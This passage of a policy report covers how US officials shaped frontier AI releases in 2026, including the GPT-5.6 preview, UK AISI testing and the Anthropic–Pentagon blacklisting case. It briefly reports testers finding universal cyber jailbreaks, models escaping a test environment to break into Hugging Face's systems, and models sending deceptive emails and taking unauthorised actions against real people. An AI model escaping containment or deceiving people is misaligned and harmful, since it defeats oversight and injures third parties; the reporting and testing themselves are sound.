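Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so we can't attribute all of it to the order. The research promise comes closest to affecting Anthropic's product roadmap, because staff and chips used for government priorities aren't available for other projects. The company didn't say how many it would set aside. None of the published terms specified what kind of model Anthropic should train next.

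The June 12 order was a veto in the sense used earlier, and the government then used it to set conditions. Officials required Anthropic to address their concerns, but the public record contains no evidence that they specified the classifier's design, which would have counted as direction. For European customers, the veto mattered more than the conditions for lifting it. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to develop its own AI.

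### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its planned launch, and chief executive Sam Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. The company knew it might have to release the model in stages but did not expect officials to approve each early customer individually, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

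The Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, two White House offices that coordinate policy and advise the president, asked OpenAI to release its next model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

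Lutnick also spoke to Altman on Wednesday, June 24. Axios reported that he wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. But The Information, as relayed by The Decoder, reported that Lutnick warned OpenAI not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies, even though the company had already told senior officials about its plan for a limited release. Lutnick's department had forced Anthropic's models off the market 12 days earlier, which Altman would have had in mind whether or not Lutnick mentioned it.

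The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting access at the government's request. It had agreed because this seemed the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, but it objected to making such a process the "long-term default" because the process kept good tools from the people who needed them, including defenders.

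That explanation suggests OpenAI saw the request as a condition. Officials had no order in force against the company and, as far as anyone has reported, did not threaten one. But OpenAI believed that accepting a narrow preview would make it easier to release the model widely soon afterwards.

CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI announced the date that night and released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

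A White House official rejected the description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies." This is accurate as a statement about Executive Order 14409, and OpenAI could have ignored the request without breaking any known rule.

The statement is hard to accept as a description of what happened. The White House had asked OpenAI to limit the scope of the release, and the company did so. An anonymous source used the term "green light", and OpenAI itself also said that it had received one from government leaders (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). The company didn't legally need permission, but it waited until it had something very like it. Critics quoted in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan,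 2026) called the new practice a "backdoor" or "informal" licensing regime, with no published criteria and no way to appeal.

The government probably didn't cause all 13 days of the wait. OpenAI was already considering a release in stages. Roytburg and Nolan reported that human testers would spend two more weeks attacking the model before the full launch. Four private testing firms began testing on June 3 and continued for more than a month, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), so their work also overlapped with the preview. Without the request, OpenAI might have released the model a few days earlier, or to far more than 20 companies at first. There isn't enough public evidence to quantify the difference.

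### What did OpenAI change?

On the day of the general release, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He didn't say what the changes were. They could have involved classifiers, the rules on who could use the strongest cyber features, or the launch plan.

The system card gives some hints about the changes Altman meant. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledged that they would hinder some legitimate users. OpenAI lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model, much as Anthropic does with Fable 5. But OpenAI was already calling the safeguards its strongest yet when the preview began, so we can't assume that the stricter filters were among those changes.

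In the clearest published example of government testers influencing the model, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI changed them in response. With much the same inside access as in 2025, the testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one and released the model, although UK AISI expected more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

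This makes the treatment of Fable 5 harder to explain. Anthropic lost its model for 19 days over a narrow jailbreak, when nobody had reported a universal one, while GPT-5.6 went on general sale after testers had repeatedly found universal jailbreaks. The difference may be justified, since OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself, and Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, was probably more dangerous. But officials published no standard for which combinations of ability and weakness were acceptable. OpenAI could therefore have learned from Anthropic's experience to keep officials on its side, but not how strong its safeguards had to be.

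In public, Altman was fairly positive about the experience. He supported government testing if it was "understandable, fair and quick," and he guessed that the process would go much more smoothly for the next model.

### The releases of autumn 2026

The next big test was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3 and which was an obvious candidate for officials to hold back that autumn. It was the first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber capability on OpenAI's scale, one step above GPT-5.6. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

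OpenAI did slow the release, but reportedly because of its own assessment. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company added safety testing after deciding that the model might reach the critical level. It also had a recent accident to worry about, disclosed in July, in which some of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

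OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days." Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the early stage would give businesses time to fix weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber features for a small group of trusted testers. The plan looks much like the one officials had requested in June, but this time OpenAI presented it as its own and did not complain.

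OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes internal and external testing but names no government agency. It is only a summary, so the omission may mean little. The White House's list of withheld records, described in the last section, includes messages clearing early users of a covered model as late as September 17, two weeks after Astra's launch. Officials were evidently still choosing or approving some companies' partners then, though the list doesn't identify the models.

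Later that month OpenAI scrapped the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security problems (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). This was a much bigger decision than any that officials are known to have requested, and Mills did not report any government role. Companies can cancel models for their own reasons, so a late or missing release isn't evidence of pressure from Washington.

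Google's case is the best documented of the autumn. On September 30, it gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners and said it was taking part in the government's voluntary process. It said it would expand access after more testing but set no date for a public release, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). On October 13, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use the model.

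The wait was 13 days, the same as for GPT-5.6. That could be a coincidence, since both companies wanted time for tests and two weeks is a natural length for a short preview. The delay was also minor compared with one Google had caused itself. It had promised a major model for June, never released it, and fell months behind its competitors, which Mills attributed partly to low morale at Google DeepMind.

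| Model | First outside users | General release | Wait or interruption | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | June 9, restored July 1 | 19 days off the market | Commerce Department order |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | July 9 | 13 days | White House request; more testing |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Promised within days | Earlier delay of several weeks to parts of its development | OpenAI's own safety work |
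| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30 | October 13 | 13 days | More testing, alongside the voluntary government process |

Anthropic kept updating the models that the government had taken down with its June order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes the same arrangement as before: a heavily protected version for general use and a less restricted one for selected users. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The launches don't show whether officials asked for changes to the new versions.

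That autumn, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Ticong (2026), *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The decision worried British officials, but the company went ahead with the release. UK AISI could not make it wait for test results. The American testing centre also lacks this power, but its parent department had already shown that it could take a model off the market.

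There is no public evidence that government testing changed a release date in the autumn of 2026, but the process seems to have become more routine. OpenAI used its launch announcement in June to argue against the government's approach, while Google only mentioned in September that it was taking part.

A routine review can still delay a release without changing any announced date, because companies can plan for it. Suppose officials used the full 30 days the order allows before Google's preview on September 30. They would have received Gemini 4 Argon on August 31, 43 days before its general release. Google would have known about the review in advance and could have chosen its launch date to fit, so the review might have delayed the release by several weeks.

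## Who chooses the first users, and who is consulted?

In the spring of 2026, AI companies chose the first users of their most powerful models themselves. Since June, US officials have helped make that choice for models with strong hacking abilities. In September, the officials also asked two companies to keep new models from British government testers, which affected whom the companies could consult as well as whom they could serve.

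### The companies' own lists

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026 to give cyber defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, while withholding it from the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The partners were to look for more flaws in their own software, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

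On June 2 Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each organisation had to meet the company's security requirements, and a successful attack on its code had to be potentially catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among those given access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic had worked with the US government and others before the expansion, but it presented the decision as its own.

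These criteria favour organisations whose software many others rely on. A firm that makes billing software for a few hundred clinics probably wouldn't qualify, even if one attack could put it out of business.

OpenAI relies more on applications. In May it released GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Its access programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. In the Blue tier, some models refuse fewer requests during defensive work, such as checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply if they verify their identity and use a physical security key. The Red tier adds specialised models that can help write working attacks, and only approved businesses can join.

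OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity and intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could contribute to wider security. A contract doesn't guarantee access.

### Gold Eagle and the approval of partners

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 had called for. Officials worked with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to develop a platform where outsiders report flaws that AI tools have found. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, a senior official said Gold Eagle would also use closed models, including Mythos, to search for flaws.

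In the same week, CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would also decide which partners could use new models. Quartz's summary of the story attributed this to a person familiar with the matter and said that Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore need Washington's approval before bringing anyone into a launch. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* noted that CNBC had two sources for the broader claim that the administration was taking this decision away from the companies.

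A White House official denied this, saying that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases and that working with it is voluntary. The official also repeated, word for word, part of the White House's earlier statement about GPT-5.6.

The published descriptions of Gold Eagle fit the denial. The White House's launch announcement (2026) described only work on software flaws. In September the lawyers' briefing *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) still presented the clearinghouse as a new option for sharing information about flaws. But officials had published little about how it worked. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted in late July that there was no guidance on how companies could take part or how it would set priorities.

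Later evidence suggests that CNBC was right that officials cleared partners but may have named the wrong office. The 28 withheld messages about cleared partners were among the records of the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and the earliest predates Gold Eagle's launch. Selection therefore probably ran through that office, at least at first, rather than through the Treasury's clearinghouse.

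Access to the Mythos models shows how the government's part in the choice changed over six months.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos model | Who chose |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| June 2 | About 150 more, once they met security requirements | Anthropic, after working with officials and others |
| June 26 | About 100 organisations | The Commerce Department approved them |
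| September | A set of US organisations | Anthropic, in coordination with officials |
| October 6 | Security teams that apply and qualify | Anthropic; any government role is unclear |

Officials' approval had clear legal force only in late June, while export controls still covered Mythos 5. After that, Anthropic continued to work with the government by agreement. In August it was expanding Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government" (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

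The absence of foreign partners is the best evidence that officials changed the list. In early June Anthropic planned to keep adding organisations in the United States and overseas. In September it released Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, but said it was coordinating with the government to bring in more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible," which suggests it wanted a longer list than it had.

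We know much less about individual names. No case has become public in which officials rejected an American partner that a company proposed. They may have studied every name closely or approved whatever list they received. OpenAI's wording about the GPT-5.6 preview fits either possibility. It said it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

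By autumn both companies were inviting security teams to apply to them directly, and neither mentioned government approval when describing the process. Officials may therefore be most involved in the first weeks after a launch, when the fewest users have access and that access is most valuable.

### What early access is worth

Early access helps an organisation defend itself. From April, JPMorganChase, the only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners, could use Mythos to search its own software for flaws. A bank outside the programme had to wait, which left it less time to find flaws before attackers might get similar models. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse.

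For a large company, the main obstacle was getting a place in the programme, without which it couldn't buy access, rather than the price. Anthropic planned to charge $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote, once the free credits ended. A scan that read 400 million tokens and wrote 40 million would have cost $15,000, which most banks could easily afford.

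Early access is also valuable to companies that sell security products to other businesses. Three of them, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, were launch partners. In August Anthropic began working with partners to build Mythos 5 into such products. A hospital that buys one might receive a list of suggested repairs without being able to query the model itself.

This arrangement gives the hospital much of the protection with less risk of misuse. It also gives the security company a product that an excluded competitor may not be able to match. OpenAI has a similar scheme for companies that want to build its models into security products. Members include the internet services company Akamai, and OpenAI staff decide which applicants are a good fit.

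The advantage may be brief. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in July and beat both on at least one independent benchmark, according to Quartz. But models with similar general scores may not be equally good at finding software flaws, and many American banks would hesitate to run a Chinese model on their own code.

Whoever chooses the first users decides which companies get the advantage of early access. Anthropic isn't neutral, since its launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to its models through their cloud services. Officials know things that Anthropic doesn't. For example, they might know from intelligence that foreign spies have got into an applicant's network. But they also have political interests, and they can punish a company in ways that a supplier can't.

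The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagined officials giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. It also imagined a president holding back one company's model while allowing the release of one from a company in which his family had invested.

There is no public evidence that officials have left companies out for political reasons, but they have published neither the partners' names nor the criteria for choosing them. A company left out for such reasons would have trouble proving it, and might not even know that officials had considered including it.

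### Who was heard when officials wrote the rules?

Officials consulted a fairly wide group of businesses before Trump was due to sign the first draft in May. The Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open models, along with cloud providers, chipmakers, cybersecurity companies and banks, according to The Information. The banks and security companies were potential early users, so the briefings included at least some large customers.

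The group seems to have been smaller by the time officials worked out the details. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the White House meeting on August 4. Forlini also named Microsoft. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Axios reported that companies that weren't invited still didn't know what the framework contained.

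But the White House had announced the day before that the framework was complete, so an invitation came too late to give a company much influence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the best chance to shape the text because they had commented on a draft. A small developer that wanted a change would have needed to be heard in June or July.

Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan that the scheme could strengthen the largest companies. Some observers thought that the exemption for open models would help their developers catch up, but some developers feared it would hurt them, because customers might come to see reviewed models as "government-approved" and avoid unreviewed ones. Companies that work with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

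Both effects are possible, and which is larger probably depends on the customer. A games studio may care mostly about price, while a bank has to explain its choice of supplier to regulators. Nolan's sources described a fear but gave no example of a lost sale. The secrecy still does harm, because a small developer can't tell customers what the government tested or why its own model didn't need the test.

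There were some good reasons to keep the group small. The cyber benchmark is classified, the order gave officials only 60 days, and few companies have models that the framework would cover. The engineers who build those models also know the most about what testers can learn in 30 days.

But the framework affects many people outside those companies. Independent security researchers may lose access to tools they need, smaller customers may have to wait for a model their competitors already use, and the public bears much of the risk if officials overlook a danger. None of the accounts of the August meeting mention anyone who spoke for these groups. A drug regulator can take a disputed medicine to an advisory committee that meets in public, but the AI framework had no known equivalent.

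Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules on AI, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted a civilian agency to oversee frontier models so that outsiders could see and question its decisions. Several senators also wrote to the administration asking for information.

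### Washington and the British testers

Companies also choose which outside experts see a model before release, and the UK AI Security Institute had been one of the most useful. But on September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

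The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Explaining the request, the official said "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

That reasoning makes some sense for a model that can find unknown flaws in American power grids, because every extra copy or user increases the chance of a leak. Testing also carries risks. Nolan reported that during UK AISI's cyber tests in July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. No official is reported to have cited those tests as a reason for the September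 request.

The request also delayed the better-funded of the two testers, since UK AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. Testing in sequence takes longer than testing at the same time. If each tester needed three weeks, a company would have to add three weeks to its schedule or release the model before the British had finished.

Anthropic appears to have complied with the White House's request. It had already kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, which looked at first like the company's own decision. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and the date of the request isn't public, so we can't be sure the request caused the decision. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to three more models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had released on September 22. UK AISI could presumably still test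 the public versions, but it would have lacked the unprotected models and inside information that made its earlier work productive.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with Washington. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the report but included no immediate response from Trump's representatives or either company. The reported reversal came 17 days after the request became public, and officials gave no public reason for it.

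As far as anyone has reported, the request was advice as defined earlier, with no order or stated penalty. Yet it seems to have interrupted a testing relationship that had led to major changes in both companies' safeguards. If the two companies have resumed sharing models, they appear to have done so only after officials allowed it. This is unusually direct influence over whom a company consults, and it was unrelated to any flaw in a particular model.

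### Who do the American testers answer to?

The British request would have mattered less if America's own testing centre, CAISI, had been strong and clearly independent. It receives $10 million a year and has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired one and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

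In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce and said that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

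An Associated Press story in November described a looser arrangement. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The two accounts may describe the same change at different stages, or the administration may have chosen informal reporting instead of a transfer.

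Critics fear that political appointees will alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, said the hope was to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts making policy for the public's benefit. Conversely, an official who wanted to delay a company's launch might press testers to describe a minor weakness as serious.

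CAISI was never fully independent, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will. The secretary, Howard Lutnick, himself negotiated with both Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. But CAISI's testers report to him through NIST, which has a long reputation for technical work, and informal contact with the White House would bypass NIST.

The offices involved make the critics' concern more serious. Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and Cairncross's office asked companies to keep models from the British. Cairncross was also among the officials who reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations. If CAISSI's staff report to the people who make such requests, those people can influence the evidence for their own decisions, and outsiders can't check that evidence.

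Supporters of the change argue that working closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. It could also help companies like OpenAI, which had to satisfy several agencies before releasing GPT-5.6 and might have had an answer sooner from a single chain of command. The White House could get these benefits without the change by funding CAISI properly and naming one office to deal with companies, while leaving the testers' findings to NIST.

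The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks. Neither the force nor the report would show whether someone had softened a particular test result. Having a second government test the same model might reveal this, because its staff could reach a different conclusion and tell the company. For American models, UK AISI is the obvious candidate, if Washington keeps letting companies work with it.

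## Can a government customer decide what a model will do?

A government customer can decide a lot about the copy of a model it buys. It can negotiate the contract, pay for a special version and run that version on its own classified networks. It has much less say over the model everyone else gets, unless it can threaten the company's other business. The Pentagon made such a threat against Anthropic in February 2026, and nine months later they were still in court over it.

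### What the buyer controls

AI companies build safeguards into their models and write usage rules into their contracts. The public version of Claude comes with both, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives the fullest public account of the dispute. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Its monitoring system scores prompts for risk but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The Pentagon's contract rules were also looser than the public ones. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations.

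Agencies want their own versions because the public model can refuse their requests, as it did in 2025 with some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the government and its own partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. A customer can get a change like this without affecting anyone else, so the model would presumably still have refused a member of the public who typed the same prompts.

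Classified networks give the buyer even more control. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or its contractor, the company can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each new version before approving it. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce its contract rules and relied on the Pentagon to keep its word. It still had some influence, because the Pentagon would soon want a newer model and Anthropic would decide how to train it.

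### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Throughout this period the contract rules banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks a target without a person making the decision.

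In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered officials to put similar wording into all of its AI contracts.

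Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each ban. He thought Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency might, for example, lawfully buy millions of people's location records and have an AI system turn them into a timeline of each person's movements. The weapons ban could therefore end as models improve, but the surveillance ban would make sense until the law changed.

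The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say in an emergency. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that in December Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic had offered this as a way to relax the bans, but it understandably alarmed the military, because a commander under missile attack could hardly wait for a supplier to answer the phone.

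Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

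On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence, to get Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

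On February 26, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that access. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic."

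Civilian agencies that had not been part of the argument about weapons and surveillance complied within days. The Treasury stopped using Claude, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use the model.

The formal letter Anthropic received on March 4 was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* noted that defence contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and work for other agencies.

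More than 100 businesses still contacted Anthropic with doubts, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." That is at least 20 times the yearly value of its Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic had reason to emphasise the damage in a lawsuit, but even if it exaggerated tenfold, the loss would still have been at least twice the agreement's yearly value.

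Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the designation. The next day, March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. The laws look alike, but the differences in their wording mattered a great deal.

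| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
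| Ruling in 2026 | For Anthropic, August 27 | Against Anthropic, 2–1, September 25 |

The courts disagreed from the start. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). Her order did not require the Pentagon to keep buying from Anthropic (Lin, 2026).

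On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness," according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Together, the two rulings kept Anthropic out of defence contracts but let it work with other agencies, according to MeriTalk.

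Lin's final ruling went against the government on nearly every claim. She held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in their posts. Michael wrote in a four-page memo, the government's entire written justification, that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The two bans had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

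Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found that they hadn't proved it. She also held that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond first, and that the company did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model, and it did not dispute that Anthropic had no backdoor into models already in use. Lin also held that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

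In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority read the other law much more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. He and Judge Neomi Rao held that this could count as "manipulating" a product even if the company meant well, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

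Anthropic had argued that it could not interfere with a model once it was in use. The majority answered that the Pentagon would need new versions, each of which Anthropic would shape through training. Katsas had raised this at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Rao called the model "a fundamental black box," as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Lin had reasoned that all such models are opaque, so opacity was a poor reason to single out Anthropic.

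The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its views on AI regulation. It saw no harm in the lack of advance notice, because the company had since responded to the government's evidence and lost.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, because it comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the law. Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

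The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, and the record partly supports both. Hegseth's threat supports the majority, because he made it two days before Amodei's public refusal and presented the designation as a penalty for refusing a contract term. But the threat also followed weeks of press coverage, and a supplier that turns down a term normally loses only the contract. The public insults and the attempt to cut off unrelated business are easier to explain as punishment.

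The majority's reasoning also applies beyond contract terms. If the danger is that Anthropic could train the next version badly, signing the Pentagon's contract would not have removed it. Government lawyers told Lin that the company could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests and could change the next version. A defence secretary could therefore probably use the same argument against any of them, provided he also found that exclusion was necessary and no milder measure was reasonably available. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, called the law as now interpreted "potentially coercive" in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

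### Where the dispute stands

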